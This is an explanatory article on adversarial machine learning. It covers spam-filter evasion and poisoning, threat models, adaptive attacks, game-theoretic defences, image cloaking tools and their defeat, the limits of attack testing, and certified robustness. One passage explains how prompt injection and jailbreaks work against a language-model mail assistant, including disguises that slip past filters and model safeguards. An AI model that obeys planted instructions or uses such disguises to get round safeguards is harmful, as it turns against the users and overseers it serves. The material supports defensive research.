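# Using the attacker's perspective to test and anticipate defences in adversarial machine learning

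## What it means to study a defence from the attacker's side

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make machine-learning systems fail and how designers can prevent it. Researchers often take the attacker's side by picking a defended system, working out how someone would try to defeat it, and carrying out the attack themselves under controlled conditions. They hope designers will learn of weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

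Spam filtering is one of the oldest cases and the easiest to follow. Biggio's course lectures, *Machine Learning Security* (2021), describe a simplified filter that gives each word a weight learned from past mail, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks any message that scores above 5.0. A message offering a drug for sale scores 1.0 for "buy" and 5.0 for the drug's name, a total of 6.0, so the filter blocks it. The sender then adds "conference" and "meeting", which have weights of −2.0 and −3.0. This lowers the score to 1.0, and the filter lets the message through with the sales offer unchanged.

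This is evasion, and the rewritten message is an adversarial example, which is an input altered after training, at test time, so that a model gives a wrong output. If the filter keeps learning from incoming mail, the sender can also attack its training data. A flood of spam padded with ordinary business words can teach the filter to block ordinary business mail. Altering training data to change how the trained model behaves is called poisoning. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's history, Biggio and Roli (2017) credit Nelson and colleagues with demonstrating poisoning on a spam filter in 2008.

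Language models brought two more kinds of attack. Suppose the mail program has an assistant, built on a language model, that summarises the inbox. In a jailbreak, a user gets the assistant to write something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a sender plants instructions in an email and the assistant obeys them instead of doing the user's task, so the user is usually the victim. Spammers' old disguises reappear in these attacks. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) sorts them by what they have to get past: attackers use invisible text to evade human readers, misspellings and look-alike letters to evade automatic filters, and paraphrase to evade the model's own safeguards.

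### The threat model

Whether a filter is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) gave the idea a general form, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), still classifies attacks by these three properties.

The attacker's goal may be to get bad inputs through (an integrity violation), to make the system useless to its legitimate users (an availability violation), or to extract private information from it (a privacy violation). The attacker may care about one particular message or about spam in general. The attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, the learned weights, and any feedback the system gives. The attacker's capability depends on whether they can change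 the training data or only the test inputs, how many they can change, and how far each can change before it stops being useful, since an email must still be readable and a virus must still run.

Once a researcher has fixed all this, the best attack is the solution to an optimisation problem. For the adding-up filter, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if word *i* is in the message and 0 if it is absent, and let *w*ᵢ be the word's weight. The sender looks for the altered message *x*′ that

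minimises Σ *w*ᵢ*x*′ᵢ, subject to Σ |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *n*,

where *n* is the number of words the sender can afford to change. The solution needs no clever search. The sender goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring the sign, disguises the incriminating ones that are present, adds the reassuring ones that are absent, and stops after *n* changes. In Biggio's small example one change is plenty. Misspelling the drug's name takes the score from 6.0 to 1.0, and a sender who wants to keep the name legible can add "meeting" and reach 3.0.

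Biggio and colleagues ran this attack on a public collection of real email. They trained eight filters on 10,000 messages, using two learning methods and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words, and tested them on the next 10,000. Without an attack, the eight performed almost alike, so an ordinary accuracy test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance declined at very different rates, and a logistic regression with 20,000 words held up clearly better than the rest. All eight eventually let through every spam message in the test, at somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words depending on the filter. That is a lot to change in one email, and because the simulation altered lists of word features rather than actual messages, it doesn't show whether an email with forty changes would still work as an advertisement.

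Whether the best of those filters is secure depends on *n*, which is an assumption about the attacker's capability. It depends on the other elements in the same way.

Take capability first, in a more recent setting. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested filters for text messages against several disguises, among them a hidden control character that reverses the order in which text appears on the screen. On the bench this was devastating: one downloadable model's detection rate fell from 96.4% to 35.7%. When the researchers tried to send such messages between real phones, though, the sending app corrupted the character and the disguise never arrived. Against someone who can feed text straight into the model the filter is weak, while a person with a phone cannot use that trick at all. (Invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets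 did survive delivery.)

The spam experiment gave the sender every weight in the filter, which few real senders have. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considered an attacker who can only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks. It proved that, against a filter that adds up word weights, this attacker can still find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of word changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This holds even though working out whether a given word matters to the filter at all is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. But the attacker does need to see the filter's responses. A sender who gets no feedback has to fall back on stock tricks, which may not help. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) analysed 386 phishing emails and found no significant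 link between several common disguises, including invisible text and look-alike letters, and the score from SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. That is a correlation for a single filter configuration, so it cannot show that the tricks are useless elsewhere.

An attacker with a different goal may target a different part of the system. A filter that withstands padded spam may still be easy to poison if the sender wants to make it unusable rather than get past it. A small change in assumptions about poisoning can also reverse a design choice. In another experiment by Biggio and colleagues, on a detector of abnormal network traffic, one setting of the model did slightly better than another when nobody interfered. It became the worse choice once attack samples made up about 1% of the training data, while the other setting's performance barely changed until they passed 30%. A designer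 who is sure that no attacker can reach 1% should keep the first setting, but most designers probably cannot be sure of that.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and how to count them

A static attack is fixed before the defence is tested and does not change in response to it. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the specific defence. The choice between them can reverse a result, as it did for a detector of malicious PDF files that Biggio and Roli discuss. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that the most aggressive evasion they could conceive succeeded against their detector for only 0.025% of malicious files. The same attack worked half the time against a linear version of the detector. They cautiously concluded that the nonlinear decision rule protected the original.

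That conclusion was wrong. The figure of 0.025% was accurate, but it measured how poorly an attack suited to linear models worked on one nonlinear model. Nobody had yet built an attack for nonlinear models. Biggio, working with a group that included Šrndić and Laskov, then built one using the gradient of the decision function, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. Following the gradient step by step defeated nonlinear models too, and Šrndić and Laskov later confirmed that PDF detectors of this type were vulnerable.

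An attacker needs white-box access, meaning full access to the model's internals, to compute that gradient directly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs. Most real situations fall somewhere between. Biggio and Roli point out that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what the system is for, and so roughly what data it was trained on. Such an attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, attack it, and try the results on the real target, often with success. White-box tests are still useful where no real attacker has white-box access, because they come closest to the worst case. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box because they assume the attacker knows the defence. Keeping the two categories separate is clearer, because an attacker can also adapt with only black-box access. Lowd and Meek's attacker does this by basing each query on the last reply.

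Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The rate per attempt can be much lower than the rate per test case. If an attempt works one time in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times per message gets about 65% of messages through. An attack success rate can also include cases that would have succeeded without the attack. Salman and colleagues found that Mezo, a messaging app for Android phones, caught 89.6% of their spam as written and 47.3% after they inserted a space into common spam words. The attack success rate could fairly be reported as 52.7%, but about 10% of the messages were already getting through before the change. For classifiers, the counterpart of this measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still labels correctly under a specified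 attack.

Red teaming is a looser activity in which people or programs make organised attempts to cause a system to fail, in order to find its weaknesses. A red team may produce a success rate, but often it produces a list of failures that nobody had thought of, which does not show how often the system would fail in use.

### Patching after the attack, or simulating it first

Filter designers have mostly learned about attacks after being hit by them. In the mid-2000s, spammers began to put their text inside attached pictures, which filters did not analyse. Biggio's group at the University of Cagliari responded with an add-on for SpamAssassin that read the text in the pictures, and it worked for a while. The spammers then distorted the pictures, as CAPTCHAs distort letters, so that people could read the text but software could not. The group's next add-on looked for signs of distortion. Biggio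 and Roli call this the reactive cycle. The attacker studies the defence and gets past it, the designer studies the new attack and patches the defence, and the attacker starts again.

In the proactive cycle they recommend, the designer acts as both attacker and defender before release. The designer writes a threat model, simulates the attacks that follow from it, measures the damage, adds a countermeasure if the damage is serious, and repeats. They summarize their advice in three rules: know your adversary, be proactive, and protect yourself. The first means writing the threat model, and the second means running the attacks. The third covers defences against both past and future attacks, and they accept that in some applications quick detection and frequent retraining may work better than a purely proactive approach.

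Simulating an attack can show that an assumption about a defence is wrong. Many engineers assumed that an impostor would have to fake both traits to fool an identity check that uses face and fingerprint. Biggio and colleagues simulated a perfect fake of just one trait against a system tuned to accept one impostor in a thousand. The system accepted one impostor in ten with a faked face and about seven in ten with a faked fingerprint. The researchers acknowledge that assuming a perfect fake may be too pessimistic.

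They claim only that the proactive cycle delays each round of the reactive one, because attackers must spend more time, skill and money to find a way in. This is plausible, but no real attacker takes part in their experiments. The cycle also misses attacks that nobody thinks to simulate. In 2004, for example, a designer who had carefully modelled a sender able to add and disguise words would have learned nothing about attacks that used pictures. Biggio and Roli concede this limitation. Borrowing Donald Rumsfeld's terms, they say that models of attacks rest on known unknowns and that "unknown unknowns" remain a main open problem.

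### Whose foresight?

Researchers in the field trace its beginnings to spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and a sender, in which every change to a message counted against the sender. A year later, Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who queries the classifier, and in 2006 Barreno and colleagues published the first broad classification of attacks on learning systems. Gradient attacks appeared in 2013. At about the same time, Szegedy and colleagues, while trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, found that changes almost invisible to people could make the networks misclassify a picture, and interest in the subject grew rapidly. By 2014, when Biggio and colleagues published their general procedure for evaluating classifiers under attack, most of the field's vocabulary was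 established.

"Anticipation" has had two meanings in this work from the start, and they are easy to confuse. A defender can foresee attacks, as Dalvi and colleagues' filter does by working out the sender's best move in advance and preparing for it. They assume the sender believes the filter is an ordinary one, designed without senders in mind. An attacker can also foresee defences. A spammer does this if he guesses that filters will soon read pictures and distorts the pictures in his messages from the first day. A researcher does it by taking a published defence and designing an attack around it.

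Designers need the defender's kind of foresight, but much of the research practises the attacker's kind, so it matters how well the second supports the first. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that solving a spammer's problem might look perverse, but answered that learning the vulnerabilities of current classifiers is the only way to fix them. That is hard to dispute for the classifier under test. It is much less obvious for the classifier that replaces it, or for a spammer whose aims and budget the researcher has guessed wrongly. Biggio and Roli themselves warn that real attackers may not pursue the objectives that formal models give them, and people who defend deployed systems also have doubts about academic threat models.

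## Why theory assumes an attacker who knows the defence and moves last

Designers rarely know what real attackers want or how much they have found out, so theorists usually assume the worst case that the threat model allows, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and chooses an attack after the defence is in place. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply this assumption to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and argue that a defence should be judged by how well it holds up against the strongest attacker who adapts to its design.

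The argument has three premises: defences become known, a deployed defence is slow to change, and an attacker who fails can try again. If all three are true, the number of attacks a defence stops hardly matters, because attackers will eventually find one that works and keep using it. The designer should therefore judge the defence by its worst case. Each premise is true of only some systems.

### Secrecy, slow updates and retries

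The premise that defences become known comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, suits ciphers because an army can change a key overnight but needs far longer to replace a method that every signals officer has learned. A spam filter's closest equivalent to a key is its learned weights, but as Lowd and Meek showed, a sender can often work out enough about them from the filter's replies to evade it.

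Their result also gives a reason for secrecy, though. Queries take time and may attract attention, and if the defender replaces the filter before the sender has finished, the sender loses much of the work. Email providers and credit card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defences, which makes sense if they use the time they gain. But nobody can predict how long the delay will last, and it may be very short. The developers of Glaze, a program that alters artists' pictures to stop image generators from copying their style, did not publish its source code. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, instead ran the released Windows program and tested attacks on its output. A designer can keep the details secret and still test the defence as though they were public. How much the details help an attacker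 varies between defences, and researchers have to measure it.

Some defences can also be changed faster than others. An email provider can retrain a filter on its own servers overnight, while a company that has released a model for download cannot recall the copies. When updates come quickly, the attacker moves last only until the next update, and a designer may be able to accept poor worst-case performance if someone notices the attack soon enough.

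A spammer can retry with almost no difficulty, but it is much harder to hold a fake fingerprint up to a scanner with a guard standing beside it. To know which attack to repeat, an attacker also needs to find out whether an attempt worked.

Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that real systems can rely on some computations being infeasible, as cryptography does, but they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. A small company might reasonably disagree if its attackers would never spend a day of cluster time on it.

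### The defender's problem as a formula

Let *d* stand for a defence the designer could deploy, *a* for an attack the threat model allows, and *L*(*d*, *a*) for the share of attempts that succeed when that attack meets that defence. A designer who expects the attacker to know the defence and move last has to solve

min over *d* of [ max over *a* of *L*(*d*, *a*) ].

The inner step of the formula finds the most successful attack against each defence, and the outer step chooses the defence whose most successful attack does least well. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks, tries to solve roughly this problem. A static test skips the inner step and uses the same attack on every defence.

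An invented example shows how much the inner step matters. A designer can choose between two filters, and an attacker can choose between two attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that get through.

| | Attack a | Attack b | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Filter B | 70% | 30% | 70% |

In a static test with attack a, 10% of attempts get through filter A and 70% get through filter B, so the designer would choose filter A. If the attacker then switches to attack b, 90% of attempts get through filter A. When the attacker moves last, filter B is the best choice because at most 70% of attempts get through it.

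The designer can do better by choosing a filter at random for each message and keeping the choice secret. Suppose filter A handles a share *p* of the messages. Attack a then succeeds 70 − 60*p* per cent of the time and attack b 30 + 60*p* per cent. The attacker will use whichever attack succeeds more often, so the designer does best by making the two rates equal, which happens at *p* = 1/3. Both attacks then succeed 50% of the time, and the attacker gains nothing by mixing them. The attacker may know both filters and the odds, as long as the draw for each message stays secret. That draw is the part of this example closest to Kerckhoffs's key.

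The attacker may instead commit first, for example if the designer sees the start of a spam campaign before choosing a filter. The designer then answers attack a with filter A and attack b with filter B. The attacker does better with attack b, which gets through 30% of the time. With the same filters and attacks, the share of attacks that get through has ranged from 30% to 70%, depending on who commits first and what stays secret.

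Retries remove most of the benefit of randomising. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. With filter B alone it is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, so randomising's advantage shrinks from 20 percentage points to three. The 97% assumes a fresh draw for every attempt. If the designer draws once and keeps the same filter, an attacker who tries attack a three times and attack b twice gets through about 99% of the time. Limiting the number of attempts would help more than any choice between the filters.

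### Spam filtering as a game

The two-filter example specifies the payoffs and the possible moves. Researchers who model spam filtering as a game have to specify these themselves and also decide who moves last.

Dalvi and colleagues gave the last move to the filter. In their model, the sender gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses one unit for each word added, so padding a message is worthwhile only up to about 20 words. They tested the model on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages, and it missed all 481 after the sender padded them with the words that made them look most legitimate. The filter then responded by estimating, for each incoming message, how likely it was to be spam that the sender had disguised. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked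 no legitimate mail. The filter recovered less against a sender who replaced words with synonyms, where missed messages fell from 408 to 164.

This recovery is striking, but the researchers had given the filter the sender's exact budget, prices and method, and had given the sender no chance to reply. When they let the two sides take turns, the filter's results swung between two values for as long as the game went on. Words that the sender added in one round counted as signs of spam in the next, so the sender dropped them. The filter then treated them as innocent again, and the sender went back to using them.

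Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the filter commit first. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) commits to a move, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. The leader plans by working backwards: predict the follower's reply to each possible move, then choose the move with the least harmful reply. In their model the leader is the filter's designer, who chooses a set of weights *w*, and the follower is the sender, who turns the old mail into new mail *x*′. The designer's problem is

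min over *w* of [ max over *x*′ in *R*(*w*) of *C*(*w*, *x*′) ],

where *C* is the designer's cost and *R*(*w*) is the set of replies that cost the sender least once the weights are known. The maximum is there only to deal with ties. If several replies suit the sender equally well, the designer plans for the most harmful.

This formula differs from the earlier one in *R*(*w*). The follower pursues its own interests, which need not be the exact opposite of the leader's. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the reverse of an email provider's wish to catch spam without blocking real mail. Planning for the most harmful attack can therefore be too pessimistic.

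Suppose that sending a hundred messages with attack b in the two-filter example costs as much as the attacker earns from 85 deliveries. Against filter A, attack b now nets the value of 5 deliveries and attack a nets 10, so the attacker uses attack a and only 10% of messages get through. Filter A becomes the right choice, although the min-max formula would still select filter B, at 70%. But the designer needs an accurate estimate of the cost. If attack b really costs 75, it nets 15 against filter A, so the attacker uses it and 90% of messages get through.

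Brückner and Scheffer tried their filters on four collections of real email. They trained each filter on 400 messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest and tested it on later mail. Their best version was significantly better than a standard filter (a support vector machine) in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It also beat a version built on the worst-case assumption by 48 to 9, which supports their complaint that the assumption is too pessimistic. Against an earlier model of theirs in which both sides move at once, it won by only 16 to 14, so the order of moves seems to have made little difference on this mail. On the one collection that covered only about three months, most of the filters did about equally well. No spammer had seen these filters, and the later mail came from people responding to other filters or just selling new things. The experiment is therefore a good measure of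 how well a filter keeps working as email changes, but it gives little evidence of how the filter would perform against a sender who had studied it.

Both models assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this is unlikely and hope that rough guesses will do, but much can depend on a guess, as the price of attack b shows. Brückner and Scheffer also treat all senders, honest and dishonest, as a single player.

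Listing the possible strategies is harder still. With a vocabulary of only five words, there are 32 possible messages, since each word is either present or absent. A filter can block any selection of these messages, so there are more than four billion possible filters. Dalvi and colleagues therefore set aside the search for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, and studied one move by each side. They also note that equilibrium strategies, including randomised ones, rely on the opponent playing optimally, which real spammers may not do.

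The list of attacks can also be incomplete, as it was when spammers started using pictures, and one missing attack can change which filter is better. If the list omits an attack c that gets past filter A 20% of the time and filter B 95% of the time, filter A has the better worst case after all.

### Altered photographs and the reversed order of moves

A spam filter's owner commits first, and spammers then adapt. Data cloaking reverses this order. People slightly alter their own pictures before posting them, so that a model trained on the pictures learns something false. This is technically poisoning, but the people doing it want protection, and they have to commit first. The model's owner can then adapt.

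*Fawkes* (2020) introduced a cloaking tool against facial recognition. A system that collects someone's cloaked photos learns to associate the person with features their real face lacks, so it fails to recognise them in an unaltered photo, such as one from a security camera. Its developers reported 100% success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival tool, objected that these tests used a gallery of only 50 images.

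*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) raised a more basic objection. Once a company has copied a cloaked photo, its owner can no longer change the cloak, while the company can keep trying new training methods to defeat it for as long as it likes. The cloaking tool is also public, so the premises of the worst-case argument hold here in their strongest form. The owner will probably never find out whether the cloak worked.

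They tested this on photographs of 530 celebrities. One ordinary recognition model had an error rate of 55% to 77% for cloaked users and 8% for everyone else. Then, acting as the company, they ran the cloaking tools on other people's photos and trained the model to treat cloaked and uncloaked pictures of the same person alike. After that, the model recognised cloaked users as well as anyone else. Training a model this way is much easier than adversarial training, because the cloak is fixed and cannot be adapted to the new model.

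A company that knows nothing about cloaking can wait for better models. In April 2021 the Fawkes developers released an update that caused 100% error on the model it targeted, but the update failed against MagFace, a recognition model published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a model the researchers had adapted from CLIP, OpenAI's general image model. An update also could not protect old photos. When a user had cloaked half their photos with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, the error rate on the targeted model was only 6%.

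Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race here. A better cloak protects only new photos, and because faces change slowly, the company can ignore those and keep using the old ones. It can even use only photos taken before cloaking tools existed. (Someone who disguises their face in front of a camera moves last instead, because the recognition system was trained first.) The experiments made the company's task easier in some ways, by using tidy datasets and one cloaked user at a time. A cloak with secret randomness for each user might also defeat a company that trains against the tool, though not one that waits, and designing such a cloak was an open problem in 2021.

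Artists who want to stop image generators from copying their style face the same difficulty. The developers of Glaze warned users in *Glaze* (2023) that future attacks might defeat the tool, but hoped it would give some protection until the law caught up. Hönig and colleagues got past Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, with techniques that already existed when the tools appeared. One method adds random noise to a picture and then runs a standard upscaling model on it. Glaze's protection weakened considerably even when they just trained the copying model with a different script, without trying to remove the protection. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which resists those particular attacks but cannot protect copies that someone has already downloaded.

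Later attacks have needed less and less skill. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) learns from public examples what the protective changes look like and then removes them. According to the University of Cambridge, it detected pictures treated with Nightshade, a related tool, with 99.98% accuracy. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) concluded from a small user study that LightShed does not work well on Mist. Their own method is simpler and more general. They asked ordinary image models, in plain words, to remove the noise, and this weakened or defeated six kinds of protection.

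They also tested whether a protector could anticipate the attack. They built the image model into the process that computes the cloak for face pictures, so that each step took the attack into account. Even with perfect knowledge of the coming attack, only about one in six of the 17 test pictures stayed protected.

Protections also tend to fail on models other than the one they were designed for, as *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) found for image editing. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) did better with a cloak that cut the success rate of edits placing a person in a new scene from 83% to 6% on FLUX.2, an image editor that anyone can download and run. The cloak also worked on fine-tuned and compressed versions of FLUX.2. But those versions are closely related to a model whose internals the protector could study, and a future editor may not be.

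Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected*, give a reason not to dismiss cloaks entirely. They applied six protection methods to 300 artworks and found that the results varied widely between artworks. After the noise-and-upscaling treatment, the best single method at full strength still protected 47% to 55% of the artworks, depending on the measure. They counted an artwork as protected if its score reached the level at which human raters judged about half the imitations unusable or no longer in the artist's style.

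This seems to conflict with Hönig and colleagues' finding that people can easily bypass every existing protection, but the two groups measured different things. Hönig and colleagues relied on human judges because they considered automatic measures of style unreliable, whereas Kang and colleagues used automatic scores with thresholds set by five raters. Kang and colleagues' tool can also warn artists before they post a picture. On one measure, 33% of the pictures it warned about survived the treatment, compared with 74% of the others. But the tool has to learn from examples of each treatment, so it cannot warn an artist who posts a picture today about a method invented next year.

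## What a successful attack proves and what a failed one does not

A designer who calls a defence secure claims that it withstands every attack the threat model allows, including attacks nobody has tried. One successful attack refutes this claim, but even a thousand failed attacks do not prove it, because another attack may work.

Security consultants faced this problem before most machine-learning researchers did. In penetration testing, a company hires people to try to break into its systems. Geer and Harthorne, in *Penetration Testing*, describe this as the art of finding an open door and argue that it can become, at most, a "science of insecurity". A tester can show that a system is insecure, but to show that it is secure, the tester would need a complete list of possible weaknesses, which nobody has for a real system, and would have to show that every one is absent.

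A successful attack shows that the attack is possible, but not that it is easy or common. It refutes only claims that cover that attack. For example, the control character that fooled a text-message filter in a lab test does not refute a claim about spam sent from ordinary phones.

### Why countermeasures pile up

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) uses the same asymmetry to argue that no observation can refute the claim that a system must have countermeasure X to be secure. Refuting it would require finding a system that is secure without X, but nobody can observe that a system is secure, since an attack may still come. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that does not refute the rule that passwords must be longer.

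Countermeasures therefore accumulate, because a new or merely imagined attack is a reason to add one, but no possible observation is a reason to remove one. Rules that make sense individually can become absurd in combination. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts, each with a different random password of moderate strength (40 bits), would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

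The weaker claim that X "improves security" is not much easier to refute. Even if people who use X suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, a supporter can answer that the attack it prevents is rare, that attackers happened to find an easier way in, or that X is a backup, like lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk.

This is a problem for anyone who plans against hypothetical attackers, as researchers in adversarial machine learning usually do. If a designer wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack will eventually reveal the mistake, but nothing will reveal that the designer wrongly assumed they could. For example, if an email provider pays to protect its filter against a sender who knows every weight, five years without such an attack would not show that the money was wasted, because such a sender might still appear later.

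Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a countermeasure should make a visible difference. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't work as a condition, because nobody can ever show that it has been met. "A sender who changes up to 30 words per message" is much better, because anyone can run the filter against that sender with and without the countermeasure. If the results are the same, the claim that the countermeasure makes a difference was false. A written threat model supplies conditions of this kind, and sometimes an observation then shows that a countermeasure is unnecessary. For example, a company worried only about spam from phones can skip protection against the control character as long as messaging apps don't deliver it.

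Herley notes that adapting usually takes attackers effort or money, and that realistic assumptions about their knowledge and expenses let defenders reason about likely attacks instead of all conceivable ones. Recurring defensive measures should have stronger evidence behind them than one-time efforts, because an unnecessary password rule wastes users' time every day, while an unnecessary proof wastes effort only once. These considerations don't settle whether the 30-word sender will ever appear, but they separate that guess from the question of whether the countermeasure works.

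### What a run of failures is worth

Failed attacks do carry some information, and under strong assumptions a tester can calculate how much. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1% this is about 4.9%, so a tester who sees no success in 300 attempts can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1%. (For other sample sizes, three divided by the number of attempts is a good approximation.)

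An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt is likely to succeed eventually if the attacker can keep retrying. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. To keep that chance to 5% or less, the success rate per attempt must be no higher than roughly one in 10,000. A designer would need about 29,000 attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

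The assumptions are usually a bigger problem than the sample size. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools. With two of the three language models, the agent resisted all 141 runs of the harder prompt injections. But those runs were 47 combinations of task and attack, each repeated three times, and repeating an attack provides less evidence than trying a new one. Garby and colleagues therefore counted 47 cases and reported a resistance rate between 92.4% and 100%. Treating the runs as independent would have raised the lower end to 97.3%.

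The 1% bound also depends on where the attacks came from. It applies to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300, for instance from the same public collection, and a real attacker has no reason to draw from that collection. Šrndić and Laskov could have repeated their first attack on their PDF detector any number of times without learning that a gradient attack would later defeat it. An adaptive attacker also breaks the independence assumption by using what each attempt reveals to plan the next, so the chance of success may be tiny on the first attempt and large on the four-hundredth.

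### Penetrate and patch

In *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, McGraw (2006) made a practical version of this complaint about software testing. He called a set of ready-made attacks a "badness-ometer", a gauge whose readings run from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". Software that fails such tests is in very bad shape, but the owner of software that passes learns only that it passed those tests. Even a list of real flaws is hard to interpret, because a customer who learns of two ways to break in cannot tell whether there are more.

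McGraw criticised "penetrate and patch" for the same reason. In this practice, testers break into finished software, and the holes they find are repaired before release. The repairs make everybody feel better, but the holes nobody found are still there. The test also comes so late that little money or time is left to change the design, which may be the source of the problem. Slides by Geer put the return on security spending at 21% in the design phase, 15% during implementation and 12% during testing. The figures come from @stake, a consultancy that employed both Geer and Harthorne and sold such services, so the ranking of the phases is more believable than the percentages.

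McGraw thought penetration testing worked well for networks, because people know how a firewall should be configured and can check it, but less well for custom software. A trained model is even harder to test this way, because nobody can write down the right output for every input.

He nevertheless hoped everyone would buy a badness-ometer, because a bad reading might persuade them to build security in from the start. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, describes a more lasting use for attack testing. When an attack succeeds, he recommends repairing both the system and the method that failed to catch the flaw, then looking for the next attack. In 2023, for example, researchers found that a cropping tool on Android phones marked the unwanted part of a picture as cropped without deleting its data, so a cropped picture of a credit card could still reveal the number. A patch fixes that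 tool, and adding "cropping must delete the data" to the properties that developers check may prevent the same mistake in the next one. Böhme compares the process to mending a fishing net, which is worth doing even though some fish will always slip through.

### What a proof covers

A certified defence has a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated set can succeed, so testing it against attacks from that set is unnecessary. Proofs can remove whole classes of flaws at once. They have been too laborious for most software, though *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that AI coding agents could make them much easier to produce.

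Randomised smoothing is a certified defence for image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any ordinary classifier. They add random noise to a picture many times, ask the classifier to label each noisy copy, and return the label that wins most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability *p*_A, and the runner-up has probability *p*_B. They proved that no change to the picture smaller than

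*R* = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out that the classifier that would lose the most votes from a given shift is one that divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even this classifier keeps the same winner as long as the shift is smaller than *R*. The bound is tight, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer.

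In practice nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from random samples and use a cautious bound. This leaves some chance of a wrong certificate, but they can make it as small as they like. Sampling is much safer here than in attack testing because the defender draws the noise from a known distribution and the attacker cannot influence it.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.64 lets an attacker change one value by 163 of its 255 steps, or a thousand values by five steps each. Making every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture one step brighter is a change of about 1.5, which the certificate does not cover even though nobody would notice it. The smoothed classifier will probably still label the brighter picture correctly, but the theorem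 does not guarantee it. The guarantee also excludes rotations, stickers and most other changes that people find natural, unless they are small by this measure. A certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, and the label may have been wrong to begin with.

Larger guarantees need more noise, and noise makes ordinary pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, choosing the best noise level for each row:

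| Size of change | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

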